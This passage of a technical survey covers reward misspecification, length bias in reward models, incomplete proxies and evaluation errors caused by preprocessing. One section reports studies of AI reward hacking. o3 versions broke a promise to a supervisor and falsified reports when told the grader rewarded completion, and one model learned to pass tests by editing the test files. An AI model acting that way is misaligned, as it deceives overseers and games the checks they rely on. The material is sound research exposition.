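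Researchers disagree about how much of the growth this explains. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) consider it the main cause, together with GRPO's practice of giving all tokens in an answer equal credit whether or not they helped. They think penalizing long answers treats only a symptom. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that the other division, by the standard deviation, made answers longer early in training. That extra growth disappeared when the model learned only from answers with positive advantages, so the penalties for wrong answers had caused it.

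Measured effects are sometimes small. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers to 100 school mathematics questions averaged 281 tokens early in GRPO training and 295 later, while correct answers stayed at 212. Liu and colleagues would predict that wrong answers get longer, but the increase is only 5 percent.

Giving every token the same weight may not stop answers from growing longer either. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that a trillion-parameter model's answers kept getting longer under a loss computed token by token, even for easy questions it already got right on the first attempt. Raising the limit on answer length from about 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average length but brought little extra reward. *Ring-Zero* attributes the growth to the loss giving long answers more total credit. That explanation is doubtful, because Liu and colleagues derive equal token weights from the standard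 formula for maximizing expected reward, which does not favor length for its own sake. Answers could also grow longer if longer reasoning helps slightly and the reward does not penalize extra tokens.

Many developers have nevertheless dropped the division. Besides Dr. GRPO, the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists seven methods without it.

### Correcting a preference for long answers

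No program can check whether an essay or a piece of advice is good, so developers often train a network, called a reward model, on people's choices between pairs of answers. It learns to predict which answer people would prefer, and its score serves as the reward. People choose longer answers somewhat more often, so a reward model can learn to give them higher scores, and a language model trained on those scores learns to write longer answers.

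Developers noticed this preference and tried to remove it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether this had worked in five reward models, using school mathematics questions. For each question, they prepared a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a padded version of the correct answer of about 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded.

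The oldest of the five, based on a network called DeBERTa, did no better than chance with the short correct answers but usually chose the padded ones. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. That choice would leave a student who needs the right answer worse off, even if a reader might reasonably dislike the padding.

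Fein and colleagues then tried to correct the bias inside the reward model. They averaged its internal states separately for padded and short answers, and took the difference between the averages as a direction that represents length. Removing the part of each new internal state that lies along this direction reduced both kinds of bias. In the DeBERTa model, the correlation between length and reward on a separate test fell from 0.61 to 0.07. In a newer model that had penalized length, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. Average accuracy on that test across all five models fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent.

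The newer model can penalize padding and still show a positive correlation between reward and length, because good answers to open questions are often longer. A reward model that scores quality accurately will therefore tend to give longer answers higher scores. Zero correlation is the wrong target, which makes length bias hard to correct. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which two methods weakened the link between reward and length but more than doubled the errors on questions where people preferred the longer answer.

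*Reward Bias Substitution* also warns that correcting length alone may shift the pressure to other features. A language model that can no longer gain reward from length can still gain it by agreeing with the user or sounding confident, if the reward model also favors those. Fein and colleagues found that agreement was harder to remove. On questions they could otherwise judge correctly, the five reward models favored a wrong answer 24 to 63 percent of the time when the user suggested it. The correction could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right.

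Some newer tests check for errors in both directions. *BiasReducer* (2026), for example, counts any preference for longer or shorter answers that is unrelated to quality as a length bias. But one of its test sets contains only pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer. A reward model that always chose the shorter answer would get every pair right, so that set can't reveal overcorrection.

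Fein and colleagues did not train language models on these rewards, so their results show that the training target is wrong, but not how far a language model would follow it.

### Learning to side with the grader

Ng and colleagues' theorem is about which policy earns the most reward. It does not predict what a trained model will do when several policies earn the same amount. For example, a model that does what its developers want and a model that does whatever its grader rewards will behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

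To tell these apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI taught two copies of a model different things about their grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They trained each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, articles and transcripts. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. None of the documents described how any model behaved, so the models could not simply imitate an example.

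Both copies then faced a programming task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool. It could finish the task only by breaking the promise. Højmark and colleagues did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run aimed at ability, without safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
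|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behavior had come to depend much more on what the grader supposedly rewarded, even when the leadership wanted the opposite. It had not simply become less honest, since it kept its promise 91 percent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

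Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, and added users and a fictional European law as parties. Across four versions of o3 and 14 sets of tasks, the tendency to side with the grader rose during training. The balance between the other parties changed much less. Later versions were therefore probably not just better at absorbing the documents, since that should have affected every party. The rise was clear in some task sets but small or uncertain in others.

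Models trained to cheat showed the same pattern. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organization, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that learned to pass programming tests by editing the test files. On short programming tasks, switching the grader's supposed preference changed this model's style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the model seems to have learned something broader than how to edit them. In a version of Kimi K2.5 with the same kind of training, the effect grew much less, from 2 points to 15.

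The upward trend is stronger evidence than the size of any single result. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party for the grader and leadership models, but on three of four task sets it suggested that the user-pleasing model leaned slightly toward the grader. The absolute numbers may therefore overstate how much a model favors its grader, but that error would not explain why the gap grows. The trend comes from a single training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks.

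If this trend holds more widely, it limits how much a better reward can achieve. Removing a faulty bonus or a length bias changes which behavior earns the most reward, but it does not ensure that a model will behave the same way when it expects a different grader, or none.

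## What happens when a feature that matters is missing

An agent that faithfully pursues its reward may still do harm if its reward or observations leave out something people care about. Researchers have studied this problem in simplified mathematical models, where they can calculate how severe the harm can get.

### Teaching risk

In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) consider a learner that imitates a teacher but observes the world differently. For example, a human driver may respond to features that a car's cameras and distance sensors do not capture.

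In their model, φ(s) is the list of features of state s, and the true reward is a weighted sum of them, R(s) = w\*·φ(s). The weight vector w\* is scaled to length 1. The learner receives Aφ(s) instead of φ(s), where A is a fixed matrix. In the simplest case, A keeps some features and drops the rest.

Each policy accumulates a total of each feature over time, with later steps discounted. If μ is the list of these totals, the policy's true return is w\*·μ. The learner looks for a policy that matches the teacher's totals, but it can compare only Aμ. Two policies look identical to the learner if their totals differ by a vector v with Av = 0. This is the same problem as with collapsed inputs, except that the learner now confuses whole policies.

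The harm depends on how much v matters to the true reward. The teaching risk measures the worst case:

ρ = the largest value of w\*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1

This equals the length of the part of w\* that A maps to zero. It is 0 if the learner's features can express the whole true reward and 1 if they can express none of it. If the learner matches the teacher's visible totals to within ε, its true return differs from the teacher's by less than

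ε/σ + ρD

Here D is the largest distance between the totals of any two policies, and σ is the smallest factor by which A scales a vector perpendicular to the hidden directions. Better imitation shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged.

The value of ρ means little without D, because both depend on the units. If time in hours and distance in kilometers matter equally and the learner can't observe distance, ρ is 0.71. Measuring distance in meters instead makes its weight 1,000 times smaller and reduces ρ to about 0.001, but it also makes the numerical differences in distance 1,000 times larger.

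### A world with five cells

Haug and colleagues illustrate the risk with five cells in a row. The agent starts in a random cell and moves one cell left or right at each step. The cells have rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and each cell has its own feature, which is 1 when the agent is in that cell and 0 otherwise. The squares of the rewards add up to 2.5, so w\* is the list of rewards divided by √2.5.

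If the learner receives only the middle cell's feature, all of w\* is hidden and ρ = 1, because that cell has weight 0. The best policy moves right and then alternates between cells 4 and 5. The worst is its mirror image, which moves left and then alternates between cells 1 and 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, both policies have a total of (1 + 0.9 + 0.81)/5 = 0.54 for the middle cell, so the learner can't distinguish them.

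The teacher can reduce the possible damage by demonstrating a policy that isn't the best. These are the returns, using the unscaled rewards:

| Demonstrated policy | Its return | Return of the mirror image the learner may choose instead |
|---|---|---|
| Go right, then alternate between cells 4 and 5 | 6.2 | −6.2 |
| Go to the middle, then alternate between cells 3 and 4 | 2.1 | −2.1 |

If the learner also receives the last cell's feature, ρ falls to √0.6, or about 0.77, because that cell accounts for 1/2.5 = 0.4 of the squared length of w\*. The actual loss falls to zero. Only the best policy spends as much discounted time in the last cell as the teacher does, so a learner that matches the teacher's totals must have found it. The bound still allows a large loss because ρ does not depend on which policies are possible in this world.

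### Choosing a feature to add

Haug and colleagues assume that the teacher has to choose features from a fixed list, such as the sensors available for a car. Otherwise, the teacher would add the true reward as a feature, which would bring ρ to zero at once. Their algorithm adds the feature that lowers ρ the most, lets the learner imitate the teacher again, and repeats.

In the five-cell world, it would first add cell 1 or 5, which lowers ρ to 0.77. Adding the other end cell lowers ρ to 0.45, and adding cells 2 and 4 lowers ρ to 0.32 and then 0.

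Haug and colleagues tested the algorithm on grids of 20 by 20 cells with 100 true features and 70 features that the teacher could add. It did much better than adding features at random and slightly worse than a method that simulates the learner's training with every candidate feature. That method is far slower and requires knowing how the learner learns. Learners with a high teaching risk often performed well anyway, especially when later rewards counted for almost as much as early ones, because such a learner needs to know only one good place, even a distant one.

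Teaching risk is hard to use in practice mainly because calculating it requires w\*. A developer who has forgotten a feature can't use ρ to discover it. The method suits an expert who already knows what matters and wants to teach a learner with poorer information.

Robotics researchers have developed ways to add a feature after a person notices a mistake. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the person guides a robot arm from states where the missing feature is strong to states where it is weak. For example, someone who wants the arm to avoid a laptop could start with the arm above the laptop and move it away. The robot learns the feature from its raw measurements and adds it to its reward. This required less data than learning a whole new reward from demonstrations, and the resulting reward generalized better.

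A robot can also detect signs that a feature is missing. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes a robot arm that estimates how well any of the rewards it can represent explains a person's corrections. If none explains them well, the robot has reason not to draw firm conclusions from those corrections. The robot doesn't need to know the true reward to do this, but someone must be there to correct it.

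### What optimization does to an omitted attribute

Haug and colleagues' learner tries to copy a teacher. An agent that maximizes an incomplete reward can do more damage, because it may increase its reward by sacrificing whatever the reward leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) analyzes this case with a model in which people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. The agent maximizes a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

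They prove that if the agent's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the resources this frees to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy's value would go up, so the state could not have been final.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, but the proxy includes only the first two. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose that no value can fall below 0 and that the system starts with high diversity and well-being. It might then go through these stages:

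| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Best for people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy keeps rising, but the true total rises only at first. Someone who checked early would conclude that the proxy works.

A second theorem gives conditions under which the true value eventually drops below any chosen level, whatever algorithm the agent uses. Roughly, any change to the world must become either impossible or undesirable if it goes far enough, a condition called compactness. Some omitted attribute must also be able to fall low enough for this to happen.

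Both results depend on competition for resources. If the system could raise revenue without using any resource that supports diversity, raising revenue would not require reducing diversity.

### Does the theorem describe real proxies?

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the first theorem but disputes the explanation of when proxies fail, arguing that compactness is too weak in one respect and too strong in another.

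Compactness is too weak a condition to guarantee that things get worse. In Neth's example, people value x + y, but the proxy is x alone. Neither x nor y can be negative, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. Maximizing x leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of about 4.25. Compactness holds wherever the process starts, but this result is worse than a start at (3, 3), with a total of 6, and better than a start at (2, 2), with a total of 4.

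It is too strong because it excludes every measure of value with a lower limit. Proxies can clearly fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance. It holds when some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. When the condition holds, fully optimizing the proxy makes things worse than they are now. The recommendation example meets this condition because, with diversity at 0, the other three values can add up to at most 17.3, less than the starting total of 18.

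This version of the theorem is more useful because it lets readers ask whether, in a particular system, any gain elsewhere would make up for losing this attribute completely. Like the original, it applies only in the long run and doesn't show when the decline begins.

Neth also objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that omit attributes. A proxy may instead include every attribute but combine them too simply, for example by adding them up without weights. Or it may measure something people don't value but that usually accompanies what they do value.

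### Proxies that include everything

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) covers the first of these cases. Its "tradeoff proxies" depend on every attribute people care about and always increase when any attribute does. They can differ from people's values only in how much of one attribute makes up for a loss of another.

Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant kitchen on a fixed budget and cares about both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction. Suppose the owner thinks one point of satisfaction is worth ten meals, but the proxy simply adds the two numbers:

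| Plan | Meals | Satisfaction | Value to the owner (meals/10 + satisfaction) | Proxy (meals + satisfaction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive ingredients | 100 | 80 | 90 | 180 |
| Moderate ingredients | 200 | 75 | 95 | 275 |
| Cheapest ingredients | 300 | 10 | 40 | 310 |

The agent chooses the cheapest ingredients, which the owner likes least, although the proxy leaves nothing out.

Cross and colleagues prove that such a failure is possible whenever people dislike some efficient state, meaning one in which no attribute can increase without another decreasing. Every such state maximizes some tradeoff proxy. Including every attribute therefore guarantees only that the agent won't waste resources. The result requires that the attributes can't grow without limit.

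The theorem shows that harmful proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and some of their other examples are quite artificial. In one, the proxy matches people's values almost everywhere but has a narrow spike at the worst possible state. In the attributes model, the proxy can lead to the very worst outcome only if the set of possible states has an unusual shape.

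*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a more plausible way for the weights to be wrong. People often choose something because of what it leads to, so a reward learned from their choices may give points for steps toward a goal. Suppose an agent waits 100 time steps on average for an opportunity, loses 1 point for an intermediate step, earns 20 points at the goal and then starts again. One cycle takes about 102 time steps and earns a net 19 points, or about 0.19 per time step.

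If the learned reward mistakenly adds 1 point for the intermediate step instead of subtracting 1, a full cycle earns 21 points, or 0.21 per step. Staying at the intermediate step earns 1 point per step, so the agent stays there and loses 1 point per step under the true reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that even slight confusion of this kind can produce the worst possible policy in this small example. They also cite an experiment in which an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder in the game *Montezuma's Revenge* instead of fetching a key.

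### Treating the written reward as evidence

If designers can't list everything that matters, an agent could treat the reward they write as a clue to what they want instead of as a complete definition. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, developed this idea. Their agent assumes that the designer chose a reward that works well in the environments the designer had in mind:

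P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is how much of the intended reward an agent would collect in the training environment by following the written reward. The number β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to infer the probability of each possible intended reward from the written one.

In the main example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer never thinks of lava, and the training maps contain none. A robot that takes the written reward literally may drive across lava when it first encounters some. With inverse reward design, the robot infers that any weight on lava would have led to the same behavior in training, so the written reward provides no evidence about lava.

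The robot also has to plan cautiously. Suppose each step costs 1 point, a route across lava takes 4 steps and a route around it takes 8. The robot considers three equally likely values for crossing the lava:

| Value of crossing lava | Total across the lava | Total around it |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| 2 | −2 | −8 |
| Average | −6.7 | −8 |
| Worst case | −14 | −8 |

A robot that maximizes average reward still crosses the lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it choose the plan with the highest worst-case reward. That plan goes around the lava.

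"Inverse Reward Design" first tested its method on simulated maps where the robot had a separate feature for lava, and the robot largely avoided the lava. In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature and instead received, for each cell, 50 numbers whose typical values depended on the terrain. The method still worked about as well when the designer's reward was a weighted sum of these numbers.

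It worked much worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the result. The classifier sometimes labeled lava as target. If the planner receives only that label, it can't distinguish the lava from a real target, however uncertain it is about the reward. An agent can be cautious about a feature its designer forgot to include in the reward only if preprocessing preserves some sign of that feature.

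The cautious robot also misses good things, such as a pot of gold, because it avoids everything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would use its uncertainty better if it asked the designer follow-up questions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a robot that asks people about features their teaching left unclear. But the method still assumes a linear reward and a given list of candidate features, so it doesn't recover features missing from that list.

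### How far the models apply to large systems

The mathematics of teaching risk does not transfer directly to a large neural network, because the network computes its own features, which change during training, and nobody can write down the true reward as a list of weights. Haug and colleagues left nonlinear cases to future work. Inverse reward design has similar limits. It needs a set of possible rewards that includes one close to the intended reward, and it has to solve many planning problems to compare them. The underlying argument about collapsed inputs applies to any network, but it does not measure how much reward could be lost.

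The theoretical models of incomplete proxies are closer to current practice. Developers often train language models on open-ended tasks with a rubric, a list of criteria that another model checks. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. The language model is nonlinear, but its reward is a weighted sum of features that someone chose in advance, much as in the theory.

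Training a model on a rubric can harm qualities that the rubric omits. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model before and after such training. Strong AI judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but preferred the original when they judged the answers as a whole. The trained model's answers covered more of the listed points but were less concise, relevant and accurate. Checking the criteria more accurately did not solve this, because the judges were already applying the rubric correctly.

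Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell would predict this if covering more points competes with being brief and precise. It does not fully confirm their theorem, because the omitted qualities got worse but did not fall to their minimum. Developers stop training long before a model has found the highest possible reward, and a model that wrote only falsehoods would probably fail many of the listed criteria too. The theory is therefore more useful for predicting which qualities are at risk than how far they will fall.

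Rubrics also have the problem that Cross and colleagues describe. Suppose one critical criterion has weight 3 and four easy ones have weight 1 each. An answer that meets only the easy criteria scores 4/7, while one that meets only the critical criterion scores 3/7. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* finds that models can learn to make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. One remedy it considers is to group criteria so that an answer earns credit only if it meets every criterion in the group.

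Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest either holding omitted attributes constant or regularly updating the proxy to include the attributes that currently matter most. Neth replies that both remedies require measuring things that people left out because they were hard to measure. Neth more modestly suggests stopping optimization when things seem to be getting worse, which requires only a rough overall judgement. This can still fail if the harm appears late or has several possible causes.

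Developers have begun to try related methods with rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores a random selection of the criteria each time, so a model can't rely on the same ones throughout training. This may make the listed criteria harder to exploit, but it can't add a missing one. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors, which is closer to updating the proxy. It can correct an omission only if the omission causes noticeable errors in the model's answers.

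## Can evaluation detect the problem?

If preprocessing removes information that matters, the system will give worse answers, but a test can reveal the loss only if its inputs or its correct answers come from before the preprocessing.

If a tester works out both the model's answer and the correct answer from the processed record R(x), the score depends only on R(x). Differences between raw records that preprocessing removed can't affect it. This is why the clinic that stored every high temperature as 40 measured no error.

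Medical imaging shows how large the effect can be. An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies, which software turns into an image. Scans are slow, so researchers develop algorithms that reconstruct the image from some of the measurements. To test an algorithm, they take a full set of measurements, delete part of it and compare the reconstruction with the image from the full set. Full sets of raw measurements are scarce, so many researchers download stored images and calculate what the scanner would have measured.

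Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2022) found in *Implicit data crimes* that testing MRI reconstruction algorithms on data that has already been processed can make them look up to 48 percent better than they are. One cause is that scanners often surround the real measurements with zeros to produce a larger image. To test an algorithm, researchers discard some of the values and have it reconstruct the image from the rest. They usually keep more values from the center, where the real measurements are. In an example from the preprint, *Subtle Data Crimes* (2021), a researcher who keeps 17 percent of all values retains 38 percent of the real ones, which makes the task much easier.

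JPEG compression has a similar effect. At the default setting, a neural network's reconstructions looked about the same as without compression, but their measured error was 30 percent lower. With stronger compression, the images got visibly worse while the error kept falling. The reference image had gone through the same compression, so detail lost to compression did not count as error. The researchers could detect this mismatch between error and image quality only because they started from raw measurements and applied the processing themselves.

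### Robustness that comes from normalization

A test can also lead researchers to credit the learned part of a system for something that preprocessing did. Wei and Wu studied a network for Raman spectra, which record how a sample scatters laser light. Laboratories process these spectra differently, and a good model should ignore those differences. In the usual test, researchers train a simple classifier on the network's output for spectra processed one way, then test it on the output for spectra processed another way. If the classifier stays accurate, they conclude that the network has learned to ignore the difference.

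This network, however, begins by centering and rescaling every spectrum, which already removes some of those differences. Wei and Wu therefore propose a normalization-only control, which repeats the test on the normalized spectra without the network. They used six data sets and six ways of processing spectra:

| What the classifier received | Accuracy with the same processing in training and testing | Accuracy with different processing |
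|---|---|---|
| Normalized spectra | 94.0% | 52.0% |
| Output of the trained network | 90.9% | 50.5% |

The 1.5-point difference in the last column could be due to chance, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4.6 points worse for the network to 3.3 points better. The share of accuracy kept when the processing changed had seemed 18 points higher for the network than for raw spectra. That advantage disappeared when Wei and Wu left out the pairs of methods that normalization makes equivalent.

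On the remaining pairs, the trained network was 5.4 points more accurate than untrained copies, but still no better than normalization alone.

Wei and Wu then trained a small transformer under two conditions, randomly rescaling and shifting the spectra before normalization in one and after it in the other. They measured how much rescaling and shifting altered the network's internal representation. When the variation came after normalization, training reduced this measure from 0.334 to 0.041. When it came before, the measure barely changed, from 0.334 to 0.336, because normalization had removed the variation before the network could learn from it. Training loss fell smoothly in both cases, so an engineer who watched only the loss would not have noticed the difference.

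Their audit found that normalization removes at least part of this kind of variation in 12 of 18 published configurations for spectra, sound, and heart, brain and pulse signals. In four, the normalization came between the change being tested and the learned part, so the usual test could not show whether the normalization or the learned part was responsible. The audit shows that the problem exists in released systems but not how common it is.

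A laboratory that only wants robust results may not care whether they come from normalization or the network, but the source matters when someone expects the robustness to extend to changes that normalization does not remove. For example, Wei and Wu compared two ways of computing the slope of a spectrum. A classifier trained on the smoother version and tested on the cruder one scored 77.8 percent with normalization alone but 56.1 percent with the network.

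The control can also make a useful network look bad if researchers consider only the share of accuracy it keeps. In a model for heart signals, the share the network kept was 19.2 points smaller than with normalization alone, but its accuracy after the change was 10.8 points higher. A hospital would probably prefer the more accurate system.

### Bits-per-byte before any training

Tests of tokenizers usually start from raw text, but their scores can still be misleading. Researchers often compare models by bits-per-byte because a text's byte count, unlike its token count, doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Many papers therefore call this measure independent of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo tested this claim with untrained models, which have learned nothing and so should all get the same score.

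An untrained model gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary about the same probability, so every token costs log₂ V bits. Its score is

bits-per-byte = (tokens per byte) × log₂ V

A larger vocabulary has longer tokens, which lowers the first factor, but also more tokens to choose from, which raises the second. On English web text with BPE, the two factors do not cancel:

| Vocabulary size | Tokens per byte | Bits per token | Bits-per-byte |
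|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.0000 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 24,114 | 0.2225 | 14.56 | 3.24 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.1966 | 20.00 | 3.93 |

The best score comes at a vocabulary size of about 24,000 tokens, but the best size is 504 tokens for Hindi and 117,360 for Russian. Accuracy, however, did not vary with vocabulary size on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The untrained models scored 22.95 percent at every size when they had to pick a letter, while their bits-per-byte on the correct letter ranged from 4.34 to 10.00.

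The tokenizer has learned from data even though the model has not. BPE gives common strings their own tokens, so picking tokens at random produces ordinary text more often than picking bytes at random. A tokenizer that had learned nothing would give no such advantage. For example, a tokenizer with one token for every possible block of k bytes would have 256ᵏ tokens. Each token would take 8k bits to encode, and the text would need 1/k tokens per byte, so the score would be 8 bits per byte for any k.

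Bits-per-byte correctly measures how well a tokenizer and model together compress a text, but better compression does not necessarily mean a better model. Schaeffer and Koyejo studied models with 85 different tokenizers, all with the same number of layers and trained on the same documents. If lower bits-per-byte meant better performance, the correlation between bits-per-byte and task scores would be strongly negative. It was +0.02 for a grammar test, −0.22 and −0.28 for two programming tests, and −0.30 for school mathematics. Noise in the task scores weakens any correlation, but the grammar test, which had the weakest correlation, was the least noisy of the four.

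The link is weak partly because bits-per-byte depends on probabilities that don't affect which answer the model picks. Suppose a model gives the four permitted answers to a question a total probability of 1/8, and half of that goes to the correct one. The correct answer then has probability 1/16 and takes 4 bits to encode. With another tokenizer, the total might rise to 1/2, divided among the answers in the same way. The correct answer would then take only 2 bits, but the model would pick the same answer. In 49 released models, including those from *TokSuite*, changing the tokenizer mostly affected this total rather than the choice among the answers.

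### Why no metric is neutral

Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that a better formula can't solve the problem completely. They consider three properties that a researcher might want from a metric:

- With a given tokenizer, only the true probabilities get the best expected score.
- Models that give every text the same probability get the same score, however their tokenizers divide it.
- Untrained models get the same score under every tokenizer.

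No metric has all three properties if two lossless tokenizers lead to untrained models with different predictions. Call the tokenizers A and B, and suppose that the test text follows the predictions of A's untrained model exactly. Someone could build a model that uses tokenizer A but makes the same predictions as B's untrained model. By the first property, A's untrained model must score better than this new model, because the predictions of A's untrained model are the true ones. By the second, the new model must score the same as B's untrained model. So A's untrained model scores better than B's, which contradicts the third property.

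Bits-per-byte reflects the probabilities a model assigns to text and gives models with identical predictions the same score, but untrained models can score differently. Subtracting each model's untrained score from its result would make untrained models tie, but models with identical predictions could then get different scores. Accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks highest, so it doesn't fully reflect the probabilities. A researcher therefore has to decide whether to measure compression, improvement through training or success at a task.

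### Which tokenizer comparisons are in doubt

The most serious doubts concern a rule that Tao and colleagues published in 2024 for choosing a larger vocabulary as models grow. They used another supposedly neutral metric, which compares a model's loss with that of a simple model based on token frequencies, and justified the metric by its 0.989 correlation with bits per character. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that this correlation came from combining models of different sizes, since larger models do better on both metrics. When they subtracted the average for each size, the correlation fell to 0.057. They also found a units error in the rule's code. For one model, correcting the calculation lowered the recommended vocabulary from about 35,000 tokens to about 20,000.

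Comparisons between byte-level and tokenized models need more care than they often get. The tokenizer's head start can't explain ByteFlow's small lead in bits-per-byte, because it favors the tokenized model. But that lead is evidence of better compression, not necessarily of better answers. The evidence for H-Net is stronger because it also beat tokenized transformers on task accuracy. Dauncey and Wattenhofer found a near-tie between learned and copied boundaries. The head start didn't affect that result because both models predicted single bytes, but the models were too small to score above chance on tasks, so it remains unclear which would do better on them.

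Task scores can also miss the effects of a tokenizer if developers test only in English. Lotz, Lopes and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Text Compression*, trained models with six tokenizers and found no consistent difference on English tasks. But in translation, a model with 350 million parameters and a multilingual tokenizer beat one with 2.7 billion parameters and GPT-2's mainly English tokenizer.

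### A scoring step that removes vowels

Sometimes the system's output contains the error but the scoring software deletes it. Researchers usually judge speech recognition by the word error rate,

(substitutions + deletions + insertions) / (words in the correct transcript)

Evaluators of speech recognition normalize the system's transcript and the reference transcript before comparing them, so that differences in capitals or punctuation don't count as errors. *What is lost in Normalization?* (Manohar, Pillai and Sherly, 2024) examines the normalizer that OpenAI released with its Whisper speech model. For languages other than English, this normalizer replaces every character that Unicode classes as a "mark" with a space. Finnish keeps its accents because Unicode can encode an accented letter as a single character. In Hindi and many other Indian languages, however, the marks include vowel signs,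 so the normalizer replaces these with spaces.

The Hindi word उदाहरण (*udāharaṇ*, "example") loses its long *a* and splits into two fragments, उद and हरण. Different words can also become identical. Both दिन (*din*, "day") and दान (*dān*, "donation") become द न, so a system that confuses them gets no penalty.

Splitting words also dilutes the errors that remain. If the system gets the last consonant of *udāharaṇ* wrong, the score is one error in one word before normalization but one error in two words after it. Manohar and colleagues measured how far normalization lowered the word error rate of a small Whisper model, both in its original form and after further training on each language:

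| Language | Reduction for the original model | Reduction after further training |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5.1 points | 4.5 points |
| Finnish | 3.2 points | 3.2 points |
| Hindi | 21.9 points | 10.7 points |
| Tamil | 41.5 points | 21.3 points |
| Malayalam | 152.2 points | 34.1 points |

The original Malayalam figure can exceed 100 percent because inserted words count as errors. Some of each reduction is legitimate, since punctuation should not count, but punctuation is unlikely to explain why the reductions are so much larger in the three Indian languages. Meta used the same normalization to evaluate its MMS and Seamless models, and AssemblyAI used it for Conformer-1.

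Whisper's normalizer is still common, and it causes problems in European languages too. Kacprzak and Fraś (2026) point out in *The Hidden Cost of Digits* that outside English it doesn't match "1984" with the same number written in words. On a Polish test whose correct transcripts spelled out numbers, standard Whisper had an error rate of 7.85 percent, and a version prompted to spell out numbers appeared better, at 7.52 percent. When Kacprzak and Fraś converted number words to digits in both the output and the correct transcripts, the standard version did better, at 6.97 percent compared with 7.23 percent for the prompted one.

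Even the English rules can penalize a perfect transcript. If the correct text is "It's twelve twenty-five" and the system writes "It's 12:25", normalization turns them into "it is 1225" and "it is 12 25", which gives an error rate of 66 percent.

Leaving out normalization does not solve the problem. *Unadapted Multilingual ASR on a Garrusi Kurdish Evaluation Set* (2026) describes a system that wrote Kurdish in Arabic script while the correct transcripts used Latin script, so no word could match and the raw error rate was 111.7 percent. *AfriSwitch* (2026), a test of African speech that mixes languages, uses separate normalization rules for each language and keeps accents and other diacritics. Evaluations can also check different properties at different stages. *Script collapse in multilingual ASR* (2026) checks for output in the wrong script before normalization and counts word errors after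 it.

### Preprocessing that uses the test data

Holding back some records for testing is a standard way to avoid overestimating a model's performance. In cross-validation, researchers repeat this with a different part of the data held back each time and average the results. The protection weakens if they first fit a preprocessing step to all the data, because the held-back records then influence the preprocessing applied to them.

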